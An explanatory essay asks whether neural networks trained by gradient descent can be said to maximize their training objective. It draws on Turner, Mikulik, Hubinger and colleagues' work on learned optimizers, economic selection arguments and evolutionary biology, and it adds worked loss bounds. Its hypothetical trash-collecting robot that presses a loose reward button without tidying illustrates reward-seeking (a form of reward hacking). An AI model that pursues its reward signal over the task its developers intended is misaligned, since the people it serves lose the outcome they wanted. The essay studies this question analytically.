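# Whether gradient-trained networks can be described as maximizing their training objective

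## What it would mean for a network to maximize its training objective

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a robot's sensor readings, into an output, such as a label, the next word or a movement. Its parameters, which are many adjustable numbers, determine which output it gives for each input. Engineers choose a training objective, a quantity that measures how well the network does, and run a procedure called gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to improve that quantity. Some objectives are losses, which measure how bad the outputs are, and training lowers them. Others are rewards, which training raises. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a quantity can be maximized by minimizing its negative, so "maximizing the training objective"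 covers low loss as well as high reward.

Many people say that the trained network itself maximizes the objective, for example that a language model tries to predict text or that an agent trained on reward wants reward. Someone who accepts this description can use the objective to predict how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations, including those where high reward no longer coincides with what the engineers intended. Without it, they need another way to make these predictions. But people use "maximizes" for claims of very different strength, and evidence for one may not support another.

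### Loss, reward and the gradient step

The smallest network that shows the mechanism has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by it. Suppose the training data consist of one example: for input 1, the network should output 0. A common loss is the square of the error, which here is w². Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current value of w, which for w² is 2w, and moves w a little way downhill:

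new w = w − η × (slope at w)

The engineer picks the learning rate, η (eta). Dive into Deep Learning's *Gradient Descent* starts this case at w = 10 with a learning rate of 0.2. The slope is 20, so the first step subtracts 4 from w, leaving 6, and the loss falls from 100 to 36. The second step brings w to 3.6. After ten steps, w is about 0.06 and the loss is below 0.004.

If the step is small, the loss drops by roughly the learning rate times the square of the slope, which is positive wherever the slope is not zero. For the first step above, this rule predicts a drop of 80, but the actual drop is 64 because the curve flattens along the way. Larger steps make the approximation worse. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step jumps over the minimum, from 10 to −12, the loss rises to 144, and after ten steps w is about 62. With a learning rate of 0.05, the loss falls at every step, but slowly,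 and w is still about 3.5 after ten steps. The slope describes the curve only near the current point, so on a curve with several valleys the procedure can stop in a shallow one even if there is a deeper one elsewhere.

A working network has millions or billions of parameters. The gradient lists one slope for each, and each step shifts all the parameters at once. Engineers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of the data.

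Reinforcement learning deals with cases in which nobody can supply the right output for every input. The network serves as a policy, which assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation. The system draws an action using these probabilities, the situation changes, and the system receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later contributes 0.81. Training changes the parameters so that actions that led to high returns become more probable, and the policy-gradient formula makes this rule exact. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe reinforcement learning as the attempt to find a policy that maximizes expected return, which is the average return over starting situations and over chance in what follows.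 In this definition, the researchers and their algorithm make the attempt, which leaves open what, if anything, the policy attempts.

### Three claims that share a word

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes a robot in training that is rewarded by a person pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Saying that this robot maximizes reward could mean one of three things. The process claim is only that training raised the robot's reward, which describes the history of its parameters. The performance claim concerns the robot's outputs. It holds that the robot now collects nearly as much reward as any policy could on the training distribution, which is the range of situations it met in training and how often it met them. The pursuit claim is that the robot pursues reward, and would continue to do so in situations where reward was separated from everything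 that accompanied it in training. Only the pursuit claim makes a prediction about situations unlike those of training.

The process claim can be true while the performance claim is false. Suppose the robot starts out flailing and, after a few thousand attempts, bins one item in three. Its average return has risen throughout training. But it has learned to bin only the items near the can, and because every small change to that behavior lowers its return, training stalls well short of the return a better policy would get.

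Suppose instead that the robot bins nearly all the trash and no policy could collect much more reward. The performance claim is now true. In training, the button was pressed exactly when the robot binned a piece of trash, but now someone leaves the button within reach, so the robot can press it without binning anything. One robot presses the button. Another ignores it and keeps tidying. A third, which learned to bin paper because all the trash in its training rooms was paper, throws away an unopened letter. All three had the same score in training, yet the pursuit claim is true of the first at most, and a single press would not be enough to establish it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

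Pursuing an objective also doesn't guarantee performing well on it. A robot could head for a button whenever it saw one and still be too clumsy to earn much reward.

A training curve is enough to support the process claim. The performance claim also requires an estimate of the best attainable score, which is easy where a perfect score exists but hard for text, because no predictor could know every next word for certain. The training record is of little use by itself for the pursuit claim, since it covers only situations in which reward and its companions occurred together. Testing that claim requires either putting the network in a situation that separates them, such as the room with the loose button, or looking inside the network.

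### Optimized by, optimizing for

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, uses the phrases "optimised for" and "optimising for" to distinguish performing well on an objective from pursuing it. He gives the example of a bottle cap, which designers have optimized for keeping liquid in a bottle. It does this very well but pursues nothing. His other example is humans. Natural selection favoured replication, and people do have goals that go along with it, such as starting a family, but they mostly do not care about replication itself. If they did, he argues, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular.

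In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. An image classifier can have very low error and still, in general, not be an optimizer by this standard. Turner's test is based on an agent's choices, so an agent can pass it without representing reward or searching. A robot whose many habits always led it to the button would be a reward optimizer by Turner's test but not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The pursuit claim therefore has a weaker form, in which the network need only behave as a maximizer would (as-if maximization), and a stronger, procedural form, in which it represents the quantity and computes what would increase it.

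Behaviour can be too weak a test of whether a system maximizes an objective. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any system, even a brick, arguably maximizes some objective, namely one that awards 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. Calling a system a maximizer is informative only if someone specifies the objective beforehand and it correctly predicts what the system does in new cases. A failed prediction does not always mean that the system has a different goal. Mikulik imagines an agent trained in mazes whose exit doors are all red and then moved to mazes with blue doors and stray red objects. It may head for the doors, competently seek out the red objects, or just twitch and walk into walls, in which case it has no meaningful goal.

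He also gives a reason to doubt that a policy could pursue its reward. In the standard set-up, the network picks each action without access to the reward, which the training algorithm uses afterwards to adjust the parameters. The policy therefore cannot consult the reward itself when it acts. A network might still act on an internal representation, accurate or not, of what earns reward. Mikulik allows for this, and people pursue plenty of things that they cannot inspect while they act. Whether training tends to produce such a representation is in dispute. Turner expects that reward will generally not become an agent's primary target. The writer gwern, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, has argued that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

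### Which objective

"Training objective" is ambiguous too. It can mean the average loss over the data the network has seen, or the expected loss over the distribution that data came from. Gradient descent works on the first, but engineers care about the second. Dive into Deep Learning plots both for a toy problem with one parameter. The loss on a finite sample is lowest when the parameter is about 1.0, and the loss over the population is lowest at about 1.1, so a procedure that found the exact minimum for its data would still miss the best value for the population.

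A reward signal also differs from the task it stands for. The robot's owner wants a tidy room, but the training algorithm receives button presses. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For instance, an owner might press the button when the robot only picks something up, because picking things up usually leads to binning them.

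The size of this gap depends on how the output is scored. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose last training stage, reinforcement learning, uses only problems whose answers a program can check. The developers therefore didn't need a learned reward model, whose noise could have dominated the gradient. Checking answers this way narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it, since an answer can pass a test in a way nobody intended. *Rufus-Air* (2026) covers open-ended answers, which can't be checked this way. Its reward is a score from another neural network, with a deduction for excessive length that applies only when the raw score is positive. A policy that maximized this reward would be maximizing the other network's score, minus any length penalty, which is quite different from helping a user.

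Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. This is separate from the claim that a network pursues its training objective, since a network could faithfully pursue a badly chosen reward or fail to pursue a well-chosen one. When Turner denies that reward is the target, he means the reward signal itself, such as the press of a button. His standard example of an agent that does not pursue reward is a robot that cares about getting trash into the can.

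### Several objectives in turn

A current language model has no single training objective. Its developers run a sequence of stages, each of which starts from the parameters that the one before it left, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes for a family of open models. Pretraining comes first. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the objective, in the notation of the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is to maximize

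J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ for everything before it, and E for the average over the training text. A network that gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

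Mid-training in *K2-Horizon* applies the same formula to about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, so only the data distribution in the objective changes. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the network to imitate good responses to instructions, again by raising the probability of tokens, but only the tokens in the response.

After that, developers train on a different kind of objective. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the policy against it. Other methods train the policy directly on the pairs. Many developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why*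 (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can verify the reward. *K2-Horizon* adds a brief last stage for its small models, which are prone to repetitive loops, and trains them on preference pairs taken from their own looping outputs.

Each of the three claims therefore holds or fails for a particular stage of training. Pretraining lowered the loss on text prediction, but later stages need not preserve the gain, so a low pretraining loss is not evidence that the finished assistant still predicts ordinary text about as well as any network could. Earlier stages also limit what later ones can do. According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. A pretrained model starts with far more attempts to reshape than the flailing robot did, and it may already have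 learned from its text what rewards and tests are. Turner left this case open in his 2022 essay, writing that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

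## As-if maximization and the argument from selection

Before anyone can check whether a network is an as-if maximizer, the term needs a precise definition. Let X(s, a) stand for the amount of some quantity that action a yields in situation s, averaged over chance where the result is uncertain. A system is an as-if maximizer of X over a range of situations if, in every one of them, its action a satisfies

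X(s, a) ≥ max X(s, a′) − ε

The maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the system, and ε is a small margin for error. A looser version requires only that the average shortfall across situations be small. In either version, the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity, the margin and the range of situations. For example, a robot could be an as-if maximizer of button presses in offices but not in kitchens.

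The procedural reading adds that the system arrives at its action by representing X and computing with it, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Suppose one program plays noughts and crosses using a table with a good reply to every possible position, while another searches the possible continuations and picks the reply that leads to the best result. If the table holds the same replies that the search would choose, no series of games on the usual board can tell the programs apart, and both are as-if maximizers of their results there. Only the searching program computes anything about winning. On a four-by-four board, the table has no entries, while the searching program can still play once someone gives it the new rules.

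Researchers can sometimes look for such differences directly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its developers trained separate small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a probe might use information that the network itself ignores, researchers also alter the internal activity and check whether the network's moves change to match. These methods gave evidence that the network represents a board. The procedural reading of "maximizes reward" would need the same kind of evidence, namely an internal state that tracks how much reward each action would bring and that, when altered, changes which action the network takes.

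### A function that any system maximizes

Hubinger and colleagues' point about the brick, which trivially maximizes a function made to fit it, extends to every system. Let b(s) be the action that a system takes in situation s, and define

U(s, a) = 1 if a = b(s), and 0 otherwise.

In every situation s, the system's action b(s) is the only one that scores 1, so the system maximizes U exactly. The construction also covers systems whose actions depend on the past, since s can include the whole history, and systems that act at random, since U can score a set of action probabilities by how closely it matches the system's own. The claim that a system maximizes some function therefore doesn't rule out any behavior.

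Nobody can write down U without already knowing what the system does, so U cannot be used to predict what the system will do in situations where nobody has observed it. A training objective does not have this problem, because engineers specify it before training and the network can fail to maximize it.

However, the same trouble can return when the situation changes. For the trash-collecting robot of the previous section, the number of button presses equalled the number of pieces of trash in the can in every training room. Suppose the robot later ignores a loose button, and an observer concludes that it was maximizing trash in the can all along. The observer may be right, but chose the function after seeing the behaviour, so the new description needs its own test, such as a room where the robot has to open a door to reach the can.

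The best-known general defence of as-if talk is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). One can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its program, but it is much quicker to treat it as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules, and to predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and he held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail. He also considered a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is, but this adds nothing to what anyone would predict about heavy furniture. His defence therefore applies only where the description yields predictions that one did not already have.

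For Dennett, once the predictions succeed, there is no further question about whether the goal is real. A defender of the procedural reading can reply that the inner process still determines how widely the predictions will succeed, as it did for the two programs on the larger board. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They judge the models' behaviour in game environments suggestive but not decisive.

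### Firms that survive and firms that maximize

Successful predictions would justify an as-if description, whatever explained the success. The selection argument gives a reason to expect success before anyone has checked, and economists used it to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit, which looked false. In textbook theory, each firm calculates the output that will bring the most profit, but managers asked how they set prices may describe a rule of thumb, such as adding a markup to average cost.

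Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profit" cannot guide a decision under uncertainty. Each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap, so a manager cannot know in advance which action will turn out better. One venture may have a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread, and so may end in a larger profit or a larger loss. Alchian proposed that economists look instead at the market's effect on firms. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, however they reached their decisions.

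Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be travelling later, although none of them planned anything. The prediction is about the population, so if the stations move to another road, the predicted traffic moves too, even though no traveller has changed route. He made the same point about wages. After wages rise, every manager might truthfully report leaving the workforce alone, but firms that already used little labour would have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm would use less labour than before.

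Alchian also stressed that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and that it earns them by being better than its actual competitors. In a race, someone wins even if all the runners loaf. Long survival may not be evidence of skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone who met only those pairs might look for an explanation other than chance.

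Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match informed maximization of returns, and will lose resources if it does not, whatever determines that behaviour. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximization. Friedman compared the firm to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he solves the equations for the paths of the balls, though he does not.

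Sidney Winter examined this inference in his 1964 dissertation, using formal models of an industry under economic selection. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. In his view, a good theory of the firm would show when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption.

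Later models supply some of the conditions. According to Blume and Easley, the inference holds in a model where prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms pay for growth out of past earnings. One kind of firm is then the fittest whatever the others do, and it comes to dominate. If prices respond to what the firms produce, the ranking of firms by profit can change as capital moves among them, and Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. The inference can also fail when firms have market power. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that such a firm can give up some profit in a way that hurts its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself, and so outlast them.

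Selection can also favour a quantity close to, but different from, the one under discussion. Suppose that gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands their way 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss has the highest possible expected wealth, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten tosses. But only the 0.6% of such gamblers who win all ten have any money left. Under the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, a gambler stakes one fifth of the current sum each time. That sum grows by about 2% per toss in the long run and never reaches zero. After many tosses, the rich gamblers would be those who behaved as if maximizing growth, and almost all of those who maximized expected wealth would be broke. Blume and Easley similarly report that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses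 can bankrupt it.

### Organisms and inclusive fitness

*A Tale of Two Classics* argues that Friedman's defence matches the description of "naive adaptationism" that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave in criticizing their own field. A more careful evolutionist may start by assuming that a trait is an adaptation, but then tests that assumption against other explanations and studies the mechanism that produces the trait. Biologists have still had more reason than economists to hope for an exact result, because they have a precise theory of inheritance.

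This quantity is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It is the number of offspring an organism produces without help from others, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely related they are to it. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring to let a sibling raise three more increases its inclusive fitness by 3 × ½ − 1 = ½.

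Alan Grafen tried to establish when organisms can be treated as agents that maximize this quantity, notably in *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006). He proved links between a mathematical description of changing gene frequencies, built on the Price equation, and a description of an individual choosing the best available action. Every individual acts optimally exactly when selection is not expected to change any gene frequency and no new variant could spread by selection. When individuals differ in how close they come to the optimum, selection favours the genes associated with coming closer.

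These links are conditional and do not show that a population will reach the optimum. Jonathan Birch argued in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that Grafen's results fail to establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. He thought it more promising to find principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

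Sickle-cell anaemia is the textbook example of selection stopping short of an optimum. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, and people with two copies develop sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that, where malaria is common, relative fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. The variant's frequency stops changing when it makes up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, of the copies of the gene. At that point, about 79% of people have no copies, 20% have one and 1% have two, so four people in five lack the fittest combination. Selection cannot spread that combination to everyone, because on average only half the children of two carriers inherit exactly one copy. The example is consistent with Grafen's theorems, since a mutation that gave the resistance without the anaemia could still spread, but such a mutation may never arise.

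In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argues that one requirement for treating an organism as an agent with a goal is unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same end. Some genes violate this requirement. Male mice that carry one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype pass it on to most of their offspring, in many cases about 90%, instead of the usual half, although two copies can kill or sterilize a mouse. The t-haplotype can therefore spread while lowering the fitness of mice that carry it, so there is no single quantity that the whole mouse maximizes.

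An organism could satisfy both Grafen's and Okasha's conditions and still not seek fitness. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best understood as executing adaptations, not as maximizing fitness. Selection kept mechanisms that raised fitness in past environments, and each mechanism responds to its own cues. A taste for sugar led people's ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads their descendants to eat sweets that damage their health. Sexual desire used to produce children fairly reliably, but with contraception it often does not. As another example, Mikulik observes that few people are eager to donate eggs and sperm.

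Humans are therefore evidence against the idea that selection for a quantity produces creatures that maximize it in every environment. Their ancestors may have come reasonably close to maximizing inclusive fitness in the conditions under which they evolved, but assuming that people in a modern city maximize it gives poor predictions about family size. The same can happen to any species, because natural selection can act only in environments that have already occurred. The psychologist Henry Plotkin called this the "uncertain futures problem", and *The Things We Do* points out that most species go extinct. Most organisms can adjust their behaviour somewhat within their lifetimes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

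Writers on AI, including Turner, cite this example more than any other, but a single case cannot show how often such failures occur. It also differs from the case of a language model in at least one important way. No human ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it, whereas a pretrained language model may already have a concept of reward.

### The argument restated for networks

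For a network, training takes the place of competition between firms or organisms. The argument then has four premises:

1. Training favours a low loss or a high reward.
2. What training favours, it finds, so the finished network scores close to the best attainable.
3. A network that scores close to the best attainable behaves, in the situations of training, nearly as a maximizer of the objective would.
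4. This description carries over to new situations.

Together they imply that the network will behave as if maximizing its objective in situations that did not occur in training. Even if all four are true, they do not imply the procedural reading. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles evolution closely enough to satisfy theories on which a representation must arise through selection. That would help to show that a network's internal states can be about something, but not that any of them is about the training objective.

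Evidence against the premise that training favours a low loss would have to show that training systematically favours something else. One common case is easy to calculate. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, so that training lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty. Take again a network that multiplies its input by one parameter, w, and should output 1 for input 1, so that the loss is (w − 1)². With a penalty of 0.1 × w², training pushes w towards about 0.91, where the sum is lowest, although the loss alone is lowest at 1. Someone who named only the loss as what training favours would be slightly wrong, as Friedman would be about the gamblers if he named expected wealth. A correction of this size hardly matters, but the quantity that training favours could also differ from the stated one in ways that nobody has written down. One can test for this by starting training from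 a network that is already good by the stated measure and watching whether it gets worse.

Training may favour low loss and still not find it. Alchian compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but it might have to descend before it could reach the top of the mound. A robot that stalls after learning to bin one item in three is in the same position. If training repeatedly misses a better score that some network of the same design can reach, that is evidence against the premise that training finds the low loss it favours.

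Loss is usually an average, so a low loss is weak evidence of how a network behaves in each situation. If the robot throws trash out of the window in one room in a thousand and bins it in all the others, its average score is only 0.1% below that of a perfect robot. It is a near-maximizer by the looser definition at the start of this section but not by the stricter one, which applies to every situation. To challenge this premise, a tester would look for situations within the training distribution in which the network reliably picks an action much worse than the best one available. A recognizable kind of room in which the robot always fails would be stronger evidence than a few scattered errors.

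The human case most directly threatens the premise that the description carries over, and a tester can challenge that premise without knowing anything about how the training went. The tester needs a situation like the room with the loose button, and needs to confirm that the network is still competent there, since a robot that cannot recognize the button in the new lighting is like Mikulik's confused maze agent. If the robot can recognize and press the button, understands what pressing it does, and still goes on tidying, the premise is false for that robot in that room.

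Alchian's travellers show why an as-if description can stay accurate for a market when conditions change, but fail for a network whose parameters are fixed. When the petrol stations move to another road, the economist still predicts the traffic correctly, because travellers on the old road run out of fuel and those on the new one can keep going. But any one traveller who seemed to be seeking petrol was only following a road. A network whose parameters are frozen before deployment is like one of those travellers, because no further selection corrects its behaviour. If engineers keep training it in the new situations, the description may become accurate again there, but only after the network has made the mistakes that training corrects.

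## What low loss supports

The selection argument depends on the premise that a network scoring close to the best attainable behaves, in training situations, nearly as a maximizer of its objective would. For a network that predicts text, a few lines of algebra prove this and quantify the difference in behavior.

### The part of the loss that a network can change

Suppose that after a stretch of text c, the next token is x with probability p(x | c) in whatever source the text comes from, and that the network gives it the probability q(x | c). The loss on each token is −log q(x | c), so the average loss after c is

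−Σₓ p(x | c) log q(x | c)

Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this sum, known as the cross-entropy, into two parts:

−Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The part on the left depends only on the source. It is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable that token is, and no network can reduce it. The part on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the network's probabilities lie from the true ones. It cannot be negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, so Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is Σq − Σp and therefore at most zero. The KL divergence is the same sum with its sign reversed, and it equals zero only if the network's probabilities match the true ones exactly. Averaging over all contexts gives

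average loss = entropy of the data + average KL divergence

A network minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities. Its excess loss, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds this minimum, is the average divergence of its probabilities from the true ones.

Suppose that in some source the phrase "tomorrow we expect" comes before "rain" 70% of the time and before "snow" 30% of the time. The entropy is 0.611 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A network that gives rain 60% and snow 40% has an average loss of 0.632, an excess of about 0.022. Pinsker's inequality turns such an excess into a gap between probabilities:

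total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event, such as "the next word is a verb". Here it is 0.1, close to the inequality's upper bound of 0.104. The average of the square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so a network with an average excess loss of 0.02 nats has an average total variation distance of at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. For any yes-or-no question about the next token, the network's probability therefore differs from the true one by at most ten percentage points on average across contexts.

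The guarantee weakens quickly for longer passages because the divergences of successive tokens add up. Over 50 tokens, an excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, which raises the bound on the distance between the network's passages and real ones to 0.71. Over 100 tokens the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A network can therefore predict each token well and still generate long passages unlike anything a person would write.

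### From average shortfall to wrong choices

A similar bound holds for a policy that chooses actions. Let the shortfall in each situation be the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen one, and let d be the average shortfall. If every wrong choice has a shortfall of at least D, wrong choices contribute at least D times their share to the average, so their share is at most d/D. Suppose the trash-collecting robot now sorts items into two cans and averages 0.93 points per item, while the best policy would average 0.95. If each wrong can loses at least 0.4 points, the robot picks the wrong can for at most 5% of items. If some mistakes lose almost no points, D is close to zero and the robot may make any number of them, but they hardly affect its score. By the same reasoning, the share of situations in which the robot misses the best action by more than ε, the margin in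 the definition of an as-if maximizer, is at most d/ε.

One can also combine the two bounds, though the resulting guarantee is weaker. If a person chooses among bets by trusting the network's probabilities, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their estimate of each bet's expected payoff is off by at most the total variation distance. They may overrate the bet they take and underrate the best one, each by up to that distance, so the expected payoff of their bet falls short of the best by at most twice the distance. An average distance of 0.1 allows an average shortfall of 0.2, and if every wrong bet falls short by at least 0.5, up to 40% of the bets could be wrong.

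A language model that makes its own decisions may not use its probabilities this way. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the probabilities that models reported and the decisions they made when errors had unequal costs. On simple tasks, GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning had no shortfall at any cost setting, while the same model without reasoning fell well short. Overall, the models usually estimated probabilities reasonably well, but some failed to turn them into decisions that accounted for costs. On harder problems, the models that had been perfect on easy ones fell short mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Low loss on text therefore bounds a network's prediction errors, but the quality of its decisions must be measured separately.

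### Predicting behaviour from the objective

The algebra describes a network known to be near the optimum. As-if talk would gain a different kind of support if we could use the objective to predict what a network does without knowing its insides. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tried this with what it called the teleological approach, which asks what problem training posed to a language model, as a biologist might ask what problem an animal had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to remember places better than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. Experiments found that they do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the approach as computational-level analysis, the vision scientist David Marr's term for asking what problem a system solves before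 asking how it solves it.

Language models are trained to predict the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that the probability of a piece of text should therefore affect a model's accuracy, even on tasks whose single right answer doesn't depend on probability. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded one sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, but gave a fluent, incorrect answer for the same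 sentence with a shift of 12.

That wrong answer is fluent English, which fits an explanation in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose the network's processing of the letters favours the correct decoding over a fluent rival by 10 to 1. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one wins by 10 to 1. If the correct one is a jumble that occurs a thousand times less often, the rival wins by 100 to 1. A perfect predictor of text would not make this mistake, because on web pages that show a cipher and its solution, the solution is nearly always right. The cipher results therefore show that the objective helps to predict how a network will err when it falls short of the optimum, but not that GPT-4 is close to the optimum.

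The effect of a task's frequency also follows from the loss being an average. Decoding shifts of 12 badly adds to a network's loss only on the few tokens where such ciphers appear. But a much cruder model, such as one that counts which words follow which, would also favour common text, so the bias towards probable answers is weak evidence of low loss. McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the tests to five models in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They argued that some examples are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot handle them, and they did not expect the training goal to explain every property of a model.

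OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, provided a test on a network with a further training objective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, though a gap reappeared when the tasks became harder. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one. The researchers concluded that an analysis must consider every kind of optimization that shaped a system. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to refute. Before reporting their results, they had allowed that training for reasoning might remove the effect of probability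 and that earlier training on text might preserve it, so either outcome would have fitted.

Later work on the same ciphers gives mixed support. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B do well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and less well on others. It reports that better instructions, generated from examples of the task, helped most on the uncommon shifts, so the weakness depends partly on the prompt. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings give no evidence for any shift, so any preference must come from the model. All three models favoured some shifts. The larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, put most of its probability around a single shift, which the researchers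 tentatively link to the Caesar cipher's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and towards higher shifts.

Cheng and colleagues describe each model as behaving as if it had a prior, a probability for each answer before any evidence, but they say they are not claiming that the model does Bayesian inference internally. Unlike the 2023 forecast, this prior was fitted to the behaviour it summarizes, so it still has to be tested on new behaviour. The Gemma and Llama models were all first trained to predict text, so the difference between them must come from something other than the form of the objective, such as their data, size or later training.

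### Networks whose optimum is known

The sharpest tests use artificial data, because the experimenter can compute the best possible answer. Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a new coin, with the coins' chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the decomposition above, the network minimizes its loss by giving the true probability of heads given the tosses so far. Averaged over all the coins that might have produced k heads in n tosses, that probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After seven heads in ten tosses it is 8/12, or about 0.67, rather than the observed frequency of 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the initial beliefs about the coin are spread evenly. Any network that reaches the minimum loss must therefore give the same outputs as Bayes' rule, even if nobody built the rule into it.

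Mikulik and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks learn Bayes-optimal behaviour. They trained networks with memory on families of prediction tasks like this one, and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and must weigh trying a new option against using a good one. They chose families for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour, and the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from it. They also found that, to a good approximation, they could translate the network's internal states into those of the Bayes-optimal program, and the reverse, so that one could stand in for the other as a task went on.

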